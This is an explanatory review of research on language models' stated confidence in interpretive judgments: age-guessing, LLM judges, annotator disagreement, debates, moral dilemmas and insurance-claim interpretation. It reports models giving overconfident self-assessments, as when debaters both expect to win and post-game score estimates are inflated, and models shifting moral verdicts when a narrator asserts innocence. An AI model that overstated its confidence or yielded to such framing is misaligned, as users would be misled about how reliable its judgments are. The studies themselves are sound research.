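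After most sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Fable and two of 114 for GPT-4o. It also opened 108 of its explanations by thanking the user. DeepSeek, the least accurate model, gave the most self-critical explanations. It had many errors to explain, but so did GPT-4o, which rarely used the word. Lee did not test whether diagnosing its errors helps a model, since each session started afresh, with no second attempt after the explanation. But anyone who had seen the three texts and the true ages could have written the same diagnosis, so an articulate explanation is no evidence that the model's next judgment will be better.

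Some models did better when Lee added a sentence telling them that writers may adapt their style to their audience. Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, and Fable got all 72 matches right. The three weakest models did not improve.

Newer models may be better calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4o was overconfident by 60 points and its newer GPT-5.6 Sol by one. Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. But DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, is an exception, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues likewise found that newer models are not always better calibrated.

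Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against treating its accuracy figures as typical. In ordinary writing, formality and age often do go together, so the same habits might produce answers there that are both confident and right. The study had no human participants, and people might find the matching just as hard. No one can now check the record, because the signed originals have been lost.

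### People and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people. The chatbots range from ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, so the results are not a guide to current models. The tasks were predicting American football games and Oscar winners, answering two trivia quizzes, and playing a drawing game similar to Pictionary, in which players had 15 seconds to name what a quick sketch depicted. Naming a sketch takes interpretation, but the answer is on record because the artist was drawing a given word.

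Stated confidence was more informative about the sketches than about trivia. On the sketches, ChatGPT-4's confidence separated its right guesses from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.76, close to people's 0.79. On the first trivia quiz, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest AUC at 0.65, ChatGPT-4o had 0.57, and people were at chance. On the second quiz, neither people nor any chatbot exceeded 0.58.

Difficulty may still explain this, even though ChatGPT got about 63% right on both the sketches and the first quiz. The quiz asked only whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, so a model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 63%, and its lucky guesses would lower its AUC. The researchers also wrote questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Answering them takes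 estimation more than recall, so the result is only weak evidence against the view that models judge their own reliability best when recalling facts.

The sketches may also have been easier to assess because their difficulty was visible. ChatGPT's average confidence for each word correlated with people's at 0.88. Anyone can see that a drawing of an owl is bad, just as anyone could see which margins in LifeEval were hard to hit. The 17-year-old's answer has no such visible sign of difficulty.

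Players also estimated their score out of 20 before and after the game.

| | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Both chatbots raised their estimates after playing, although Gemini had recognised fewer than one sketch in 20. People's estimates became more accurate. Results on the two quizzes were more mixed. Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated its score more accurately after both quizzes than before them, Claude Sonnet improved on one and got worse on the other, and people did not improve on the first. These results do not fully support the report in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account of the study for Carnegie Mellon University, that only the humans seemed able to adjust. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of doing a task,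 such as how hard it was to recall an answer, and that chatbots lack such cues. They think Haiku is an exception that deserves further study.

### Models as judges of other models' answers

Developers often use one model to grade other models' answers, so there is much more data on this kind of judgment than on guessing ages or naming sketches. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each model chose the answer it considered better and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

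Calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, which picked the right answer 77% of the time, to 74 points for Mistral-Nemo, which was right 20% of the time. Among the models in between, the error mostly rose as accuracy fell. If all the error was overconfidence, adding it to a judge's accuracy gives the judge's mean confidence. That sum is between 82% and 95% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 70%. So the judges seem to have been about equally confident regardless of their accuracy, which is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect.

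The largest calibration errors may be exaggerated. A score of 20% on a choice between two answers is far below guessing, which suggests that Tian and colleagues marked answers more strictly than by one choice per pair, perhaps by counting unusable or inconsistent responses as wrong. Their Llama-3.3-70B judge got 42% right on JudgeBench, with a calibration error of 47 points. On the same benchmark, a Llama judge of the same size in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) got 64% right, with an error of about 15 points. The prompts also differed, since Tian and colleagues asked for the verdict and confidence before the explanation, while Radharapu and colleagues had judges reason first and voice any doubts.

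Tian and colleagues also measured confidence by self-consistency over ten attempts, which was worse calibrated than stated confidence for nine of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error was 18 points with stated confidence and 35 with self-consistency.

Radharapu and colleagues tested whether a judge's activations contain better information than its stated confidence. They trained probes on about 4,000 verdicts from other question sets, with the Brier score as the target. For six Llama and Qwen judges on JudgeBench, the probes lowered calibration error from 0.11–0.26 to 0.05–0.14. Sensitivity hardly changed, with an average AUC of 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.62 for the probes. The probes mostly corrected the level of confidence and added very little information about which verdicts were wrong. Training probes on JudgeBench itself might reveal more.

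On RewardBench, an easier test, the probes were worse calibrated than stated confidence for all six judges. The results for the 8-billion-parameter version of J1, a model trained specifically as a judge, show why. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.007 on RewardBench, where it got 84% right, and 0.263 on JudgeBench, where it got 55% right. If the JudgeBench error was all overconfidence, J1's mean confidence fell only from about 84% to 81% between the two tests, while its accuracy fell by about 30 points. Its error was low on RewardBench because its accuracy there happened to be close to its usual confidence.

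Prompting can improve the calibration of newer models' stated confidence. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told model judges that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue for both verdicts before choosing. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% when it checked whether statements were faithful to their sources. Older models lost some accuracy under these instructions, but more recent ones did not.

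Token probabilities can be a poor substitute for asking a model how confident it is. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that they tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones for three Qwen3.5 judges, with AUCs between 0.32 and 0.49. Signals from the judge's written reasoning, such as whether its individual checks agreed with its final verdict, did better, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.70 for the same judges and between 0.66 and 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini. Anyone who can read the reasoning can compute these signals, so they provide useful information about reliability without requiring privileged access.

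### Carrying a correction from one task to another

If a judge is overconfident by a steady amount, a user could measure the excess on questions with an answer key and subtract it elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether such corrections transfer in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Thirteen judges gave the probability that an answer was correct on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, code, summaries and questions about common misconceptions. The researchers fitted a correction to 24 items from one task and applied it to 24 items from another, and did this for 1,176 combinations of judge, tasks and source of answers.

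The simplest correction, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, $T$:

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the stated probability, $\operatorname{logit}(s)$ is the logarithm of the odds $s/(1-s)$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. With $T = 2$, a stated 90% becomes 75% and a stated 10% becomes 25%. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the probabilities up or all of them down. Neither method changes the order of the probabilities, so the sensitivity stays the same.

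In the main experiment, with eight small judges, a Platt correction fitted on another task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, compared with 13% for temperature scaling. A plausible reason is that Platt scaling also carries over the accuracy of the first task, which may be wrong for the second. Fitting the temperature to only 16 marked items from the new task did best, making the score worse in 9% of cases.

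Even that success was modest. The uncorrected judges had a mean Brier score of 0.414, and the best correction lowered it to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would score by always reporting 50% confidence. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing unjustified certainty.

Corrections borrowed from other tasks did more damage to better judges. Among four stronger open models, a borrowed Platt correction made the score worse 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with a score of 0.232, where lower is better. Borrowed corrections raised it by 0.052 on average, while a correction fitted to 16 items from the new task lowered it by the same amount. Claude was the only commercial model in the study, so its results are weak evidence about current systems in general.

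Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a good correction for a new task from unmarked examples alone. Suppose two tasks look identical before marking, but 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any method must give the same figure for both, and even the best choice, 50%, is off by 25 points on each task. A correction learned on trivia might suit letters from colleagues, but nobody could confirm that without some letters whose meaning is on record.

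### Correctness and preference, judged by the same models

Radharapu and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They had the same judges pick the correct answer in some pairs and the answer a person had preferred in others. The table shows the judges' accuracy and the calibration error of their stated confidence. Accuracy on the correctness pairs is a simple average over five published question sets.

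| Judge | Accuracy, correctness | Accuracy, preference | ECE, correctness | ECE, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56.1% | 57.7% | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Llama 70B | 65.4% | 66.0% | 0.131 | 0.121 |
| Llama Scout | 54.3% | 53.1% | 0.160 | 0.089 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 72.9% | 66.5% | 0.074 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 0.152 | 0.223 |
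| Qwen 32B | 77.7% | 67.2% | 0.108 | 0.194 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 77.5% | 66.4% | 0.105 | 0.195 |

The first four judges were about equally accurate on both tasks, and none was worse calibrated on preference. The other four were 6 to 11 points less accurate on preference, and their calibration error was 5 to 9 points higher. Differences in accuracy could therefore account for almost the whole calibration gap. The judges are small and medium-sized open models, and predicting a person's preference is not quite the same as finding a recorded answer. But if judging quality caused extra overconfidence, it should have shown up in the first four judges.

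Hsiao's study holds even more constant, because the judges and the experts rated the same 1,700 summaries, and the same experts rated all three qualities: faithfulness to the source, coherence and relevance. The experts agreed most on faithfulness and least on relevance, and the judges' scores matched the experts' ratings less closely where the experts agreed less. But that would happen even if the judges were equally good at rating all three, because no judge can closely match inconsistent ratings.

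Task difficulty can explain most of the evidence that models are especially overconfident about judgments. Tian and colleagues' calibration errors closely follow accuracy, as does the overconfidence in Lee's study, where the task was easy for Fable, which was underconfident by 27 points. Difficulty doesn't explain some of Lee's results on sensitivity. Models that were only guessing would show no link between confidence and correctness, but Grok and GPT-4o showed a negative one. Gemini and Sol were accurate enough for their confidence to be informative, but it wasn't. Still, these results come from three texts that Lee selected to be misleading. By contrast, ChatGPT's confidence about sketches was useful, and the M-ratios for sentiment were no lower than those for matters of record. Stated confidence can evidently be informative about a judgment, at least when the difficulty is visible.

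None of these studies compares questions of fact and interpretation on the same texts at equal accuracy. Such a test might use several hundred letters whose writers noted at the time whether they were being sarcastic. Models would answer one question about each letter's tone and one about a fact it mentions, with the same number of options, and researchers would compare sensitivity on sets of questions that each model found equally hard. The letters should include both a random sample and some that run against stereotype, because Lee's results don't separate the effect of the kind of question from the effect of the choice of texts on the failure.

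## Confidence where people disagree and no answer key exists

Asking the colleague would settle whether her letter was sarcastic, but for many judgments nobody has the definitive answer. Suppose a user shows a model a remark from an online argument and the model replies that it is offensive, with 90% confidence. The person who made the remark can explain what they meant, but that doesn't settle whether it was offensive, and sensible readers may disagree. We have to decide what the 90% is a probability of before we can test whether it is accurate.

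### Disagreement as error and as difference

Developers face this problem whenever they pay several people, called annotators, to label the same text. They have traditionally kept the majority's label, or an expert's, and dismissed the other labels as mistakes. This approach treats each annotator as an imperfect measure of one correct answer. If each annotator has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 annotators will be right about 98% of the time. By this reasoning, a model that expects the public to split 60/40 should be almost certain that the larger side is correct.

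On the other view, the minority may have made no mistake. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that each of these has fuzzy boundaries. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one legitimate reading of such a word and skips the argument people would normally have about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", a phrase open to interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. But if several readings are legitimate, the 98% only predicts how a vote would go.

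Some evidence favours the second view. If disagreement came from random carelessness, nobody could predict which texts would cause it. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on posts that several annotators had labelled. On new posts, its predictions of how much annotators would disagree about hate speech had a correlation of 0.55 with their actual disagreement. For preferences between chatbot answers, the correlation was only 0.02, so some disagreement may be close to random.

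Predictable disagreement could still come from mistakes, because people make more of them on confusing texts. People also make the same mistakes, which undermines the calculation behind the 98%. If readers all assume that formal writers are older, they will all misjudge the age of Lee's 17-year-old, and adding more readers with that assumption won't correct the error.

### One split, several correct figures

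Suppose that 60% of people find the remark offensive. The correct confidence depends on the question.

| What the confidence refers to | Correct figure |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person finds it offensive | 60% |
| Most of five randomly chosen people do | 68% |
| Most of 101 randomly chosen people do | 98% |

The last two figures come from adding up the chances of every possible majority. For an odd number of people $n$, each with probability $p$ of finding the remark offensive, the formula is

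$$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

A user who sees only "90% sure" can't tell which of these questions it answers. Someone about to make the remark to a single client needs the 60%, while a moderator who goes by majority opinion needs the 98%.

Training doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a proper scoring rule rewards the model for predicting whatever the answer key records. If the key records the majority view of 101 people, a model that reports 98% gets an excellent average Brier score of 0.02. If the key records one random person's view, the same report averages 0.38, worse than the 0.25 the model would get by always saying 50%. The best report is then 60%, which averages 0.24.

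In an extreme example from Ni and colleagues, a model gives the majority label with 100% confidence on a text where annotators split 60/40. A calibration test against majority labels records no error, even though the model's confidence doesn't reflect the 40% of annotators who disagreed. Ni and colleagues therefore treat calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities.

### Three substitutes for an answer key

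One substitute for an answer key is the spread of human answers. Researchers ask many people the same question and compare the model's probability of "yes" with the share of people who said yes. However, the researchers must choose whose opinions to collect.

Another test is whether a model's verdict stays the same when the question is rephrased. If a model labels the remark offensive but gives a different verdict when the same facts are worded differently, at least one of its verdicts depended on something irrelevant. This test requires people to agree on which changes are irrelevant, but it doesn't require human answers to the question itself.

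The remaining substitute is coherence, which requires a model's probabilities to fit together. If a model gives a 70% chance that the remark is offensive and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it is not, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, whatever the truth about the remark.

Only the test that uses the spread of human answers compares the model with anything outside itself. A model could pass the other two tests even if its judgments bore no relation to anyone else's.

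### Predicting where people disagree

Ni and colleagues gave models the instructions that human annotators had received and asked what share of annotators would apply a given label. Their five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot answers. If a share $p$ of annotators applies the label, disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when annotators split evenly. With no examples in the prompt, the average correlation between predicted and actual disagreement ranged from about 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the dataset and the kind of model.

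The researchers also tested the models on texts that had especially divided annotators, with between a third and a half of them in the minority. Ordinary chat models that reasoned step by step missed the true share by 21 percentage points on average. Reasoning models, which developers had trained on problems with checkable answers, missed it by 25 points, and chat models that answered at once missed it by 26. Always answering 50% would have missed by at most 17 points on any of these texts. The models could not have known that the texts were chosen for being divisive, but the test measures how well they recognise divisive texts.

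Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The averages support the narrower claim that reasoning models lose most of the benefit chat models get from reasoning step by step. When the prompt included a few examples, the reasoning models did worst, but only by two or three points. On a random sample of texts, they tended to come slightly closer to the true shares than the chat models.

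The researchers also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them alike, while the chat model's output took account of people's different backgrounds. Training on questions with one right answer may lead a model to treat every question as having one. If so, the training that improves a model's confidence estimates on factual questions could make those estimates less informative on contested judgments. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

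How researchers obtain the prediction matters more than whether the model reasons. In 95% of comparisons, asking the model directly what share of annotators would choose each answer predicted the amount of disagreement better than sampling ten answers and counting them. In legal scholarship, Engel and McAdams used repeated sampling in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*. They asked ChatGPT 100 times whether "vehicle" covers things such as a bicycle or a skateboard, and compared its replies with a survey of over 2,800 people. They argue that a distribution of replies is better evidence of ordinary meaning than a single best reply. That seems right, but the comparisons above make repeated sampling a doubtful way to get the distribution. The spread of a model's replies also depends on its temperature setting, and it comes from randomness in one system, not from differences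 between people.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of human labels. It used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with one or more of 28 emotion categories, and collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between the two spreads was only 0.20 to 0.24. So few annotators give a rough measure of disagreement, which lowers any such correlation. But a much smaller model trained on the human labels reached 0.47 against the same measure, so the chat models were missing something that another model could learn.

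Their answers matched people's fairly well on gratitude and love, which writers usually express in obvious words, but poorly on approval and realization, which readers have to infer from context. Sarcasm also depends on context, so a model's repeated answers may poorly predict how people would divide over the colleague's letter, though the study did not test this.

Developers can train models to report disagreement directly. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. Part of the reward was 1 minus the gap between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who agreed with its label, so a remark that split people 60/40 earned the most when the model chose the majority label with 60% confidence. The paper reports less overconfidence on borderline texts with no loss of accuracy.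 In the sarcasm data, an average of 76% of annotators agreed with the majority label, so a model trained perfectly this way would average 76% confidence. That would accurately reflect how much people disagree, though a user accustomed to higher confidence on trivia might see it as a weakness.

### Opponents who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested confidence on policy questions by checking its coherence. They staged 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. Each debater made three speeches and privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each one.

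Only one side can win, so the researchers can measure overconfidence without knowing which. If the two debaters report probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, their average overconfidence is

$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 - 1}{2}$$

If both sides say they have a 75% chance of winning, the winner's estimate is 25 points too low and the loser's is 75 points too high. Their estimates are therefore 25 points too high on average, whoever wins.

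The debaters' average confidence was 72.9% after their opening speeches, before they had seen the other side's case, and 83.3% after their closing speeches. Against a 50% baseline, they were overconfident by 23 points at the start and 33 at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with confidence above 75%.

Prasad and Nguyen call that last result a logical impossibility, which is too strong. Each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so in a single debate both might have had good reason to think they were ahead. This doesn't justify the models' average confidence, because half of all debaters lose, so well-calibrated debaters must average about 50% over many debates.

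Models grew more confident even when they debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable. Their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, so the result does not come from models believing that they had weaker opponents. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they began at 50.0% on average and finished at 57.1%. The most effective remedy was telling models to consider why the opponent might win, which cut the rise to three points.

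Prasad and Nguyen tried the usual alternative, a panel of judges, by having other models judge the debates. This failed because the judges contradicted one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The coherence test avoids this problem because it doesn't require a verdict.

American college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident. They put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

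Liu and colleagues cite these debates as evidence that models are still far from giving effective confidence judgments. But the debates test only calibration, and a model that always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated with no sensitivity. A model told to argue one side may also be more partisan than one asked for an impartial opinion. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Moral dilemmas in other words

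For the largest study of stability, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe an everyday conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models had to judge whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or answer that more information was needed.

The researchers then had another model rewrite each dilemma in 11 ways. Surface edits changed an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Viewpoint edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all kept the central conflict.

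The table shows how often the model's verdict differed from its usual verdict on the original text. The last column shows how often the model gave differing verdicts across three readings of the original.

| Model | Surface edit | Change of viewpoint | Persuasion edit | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
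| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary randomness. But they measured that randomness over three runs and ran each edited text only once. Three runs give more chances for a stray verdict, so surface edits may have a small real effect. Changes of viewpoint flip about a quarter of verdicts, far more than randomness could explain.

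Some of these flips may be reasonable. A third-person version can make the narrator seem more distant or less sorry, and the instructions to the models also varied with the format. Persuasion edits add information that might matter, such as what the narrator's friends think. But the models sometimes responded oddly to these additions. In one dilemma, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeinated tea asks whether he was wrong to question her wish for it. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the man instead asserted "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, although his actions were the same.

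### Consistency as a warning sign

For a random 200 dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model for a verdict 15 times on the original text. They measured the spread of the verdicts with normalized entropy:

$$\mathrm{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. The result is 0 if every run gave the same verdict and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common.

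Verdicts that varied more between runs of the same dilemma were also more likely to flip after an edit. The study's abstract reports correlations between 0.37 and 0.71. A stricter analysis found correlations of 0.23 to 0.49, using separate runs for the reference verdict and for measuring consistency. These lower figures are better evidence because a fluke in a single run can't affect both the measure of consistency and the measure of flipping.

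The relationship is strong enough to be useful. When a model almost always gave the same verdict, the estimated chance of a flip was between 15% and 25%, depending on the model. When its verdicts split about two to one, the chance was between 35% and 55%. Repeating a question therefore gives some indication of how fragile a model's judgment is. The study did not collect the models' stated confidence, so it is unknown whether that contains the same information.

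GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models, giving the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of dilemmas, but a change of viewpoint still flipped 17% of its verdicts. A consistent model may be responding to the same irrelevant feature every time, and repeating the question in the same words won't reveal this.

A model's tone is no better as a warning that its verdict might flip. Explanations became more assertive after a change of viewpoint, especially after third-person retellings, which flipped the most verdicts. The shift was tiny, at roughly one extra confident word or one fewer hedge per 1,200 words, but tone would be a useful warning only if explanations became less assertive when verdicts were more likely to flip.

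Reasoning models were no more stable than other models when van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions, but their written reasoning gave some indication of which verdicts would change. When a model checked or reconsidered its conclusion under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed across them 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never did so. The checking seems to reflect the difficulty of the case, since different models tended to check themselves on the same dilemmas.

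### Changing the instructions

The way a developer sets up the task also affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured prompts on 1,200 original and edited texts. One asked for a verdict and then an explanation, another reversed the order, and the third moved the instructions into the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. On average, two of these prompts produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time.

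The researchers conclude that such choices affect verdicts more than anything in the story. However, this sample contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, so only a quarter of it blamed the other party. That verdict is the most stable and made up 56% of verdicts on the original dilemmas. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of dilemmas, so the 67.6% isn't directly comparable with the flip rates for edited stories.

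Removing the instructions, which is closest to how people normally use a chatbot, changed 55% of verdicts on the original texts. Models blamed the narrator in only 9% of these free-form replies, compared with 38% when they had to choose a verdict first. Some of the change comes from how the replies were classified, since two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66% of the time, but classification errors alone can't explain a fourfold drop in blame. Any statement of a model's confidence in a moral verdict would therefore need to include the conditions under which the model gave the verdict, as well as whose agreement is being predicted.

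### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Insurance disputes can be used to test both stability and the match with human opinion on the same questions. American judges often interpret a contract by its ordinary meaning, as an ordinary English speaker would understand it, and some have begun to consult language models. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. In one, a policy covers damage to car accessories, and the question is whether that includes a GPS device. An earlier study had put the scenarios to 1,338 people and collected about 30 answers per scenario.

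The researchers asked each question in nine ways. They swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", asked whether the claim was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings.

That number makes the models look worse than they are, because some phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the claim is not covered, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the most capable, gave the same judgment under at least eight phrasings for 68 of the 138 scenarios. But leaving out the four most troublesome phrasings raised the share of unanimous results across all models to only 33%.

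Purushothama and colleagues treat stability as necessary for reliability, but their results show why it can't be sufficient. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models, which the researchers compare to stopped clocks, gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios. Their answers could hardly have been more stable when the details of a claim changed, but they gave no information about the claims.

A comparison with the human answers exposes models of this kind. Purushothama and colleagues subtracted each model's probability that the claim was not covered from its probability that it was, and compared the difference, $\Delta$, with the share of people who thought it was covered. If the model's probabilities matched the human shares exactly, the points would lie on the line

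$$\text{share of people} = 0.5 + 0.5\,\Delta$$

GPT-4 came closest of the 15, and its $\Delta$ accounted for 60% of the variation in human opinion. But the slope of its best-fitting line was 0.26, about half what it should be, so its probabilities were much more extreme than people's opinions. The published fit implies that, on average, about 83% of people agreed when GPT-4 was certain of coverage, and about 30% still thought there was coverage when GPT-4 was certain there was none.

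GPT-4's judgment was sometimes far from the human view. In one scenario, an insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, with a $\Delta$ of 0.85, but only 17% of people favoured it.

Newer models may give stable answers that are no closer to human opinion. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues (2026), which found that GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answers relatively little when questions were rephrased but still matched people's judgments poorly. Someone who tested only its stability would overestimate how well it agrees with people.

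Researchers disagree about how closely a model should match human opinion. With a cut-off fitted to the human data, GPT-4's $\Delta$ predicted the majority's answer in 83% of the scenarios. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. Martínez (2025) found similar agreement between GPT-4 and ordinary people on real court cases, and concluded that the model tracks public consensus at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should still hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no well-calibrated indication of when it is wrong.

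## Whether models can report the reasons for their judgments

When a judgment has no answer key, people usually assess it by the reasons given for it. A model that calls the colleague's letter sarcastic can fluently explain that the praise is excessive and that "as always" sounds pointed. Those may be good reasons for reading the letter that way, but they may not be what led the model to its reading.

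People often misreport the reasons for their own judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they cited differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces and secretly swapped the one they had chosen. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In a similar experiment by Wu, 50 people compared chatbot responses and missed 91% of 200 swaps. One had picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

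*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people explain their judgments with theories about what usually causes such judgments, so their stated reasons are accurate when the theory happens to be right. A fair test of self-knowledge therefore needs a case where common sense gives no clue to the true reasons.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

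Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created 100 such cases. Each involved a different character making one kind of choice, so Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character took whichever option had the higher score:

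$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that all attributes have the same range. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for quiet and −50 for floor area, and ignore the other three attributes. A condo with 0.9 for quiet and 0.8 for area scores 32, while one with 0.5 for quiet and 0.1 for area scores 35, so he chooses the smaller and noisier condo. Someone who knew only what buyers usually want could not predict this choice.

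The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was actually using. This method finds the values of $\beta_i$ that best predict the model's choices between options $a$ and $b$:

$$P(\text{choose } a) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} \beta_i\,(a_i - b_i)\right)$$

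The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The estimated weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine being a character, such as Macbeth, choosing between two condos, and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute without giving its choice. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character and compared the averages with the estimated weights. They also asked the same questions of the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices.

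| Correlation of reported with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and one of 0.75 means about 56%. To train the models to report their weights, the researchers gave them the original random weights for half of the characters as the correct answers, then tested them on the other half. A model that reproduced the random weights perfectly would have reached a correlation of only 0.84 or 0.87 with the actual weights. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80,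 although people report on their own preferences and can draw on common sense.

This experiment is the best evidence that a model can have self-knowledge about a judgment. How to weigh quiet against floor area is a matter of taste, but the experiment still lets us check whether the model accurately reports the weights it uses. The result is also hard to explain on the sceptical view, because the text gave no clue to the weights and the original models could not report them when given the same text.

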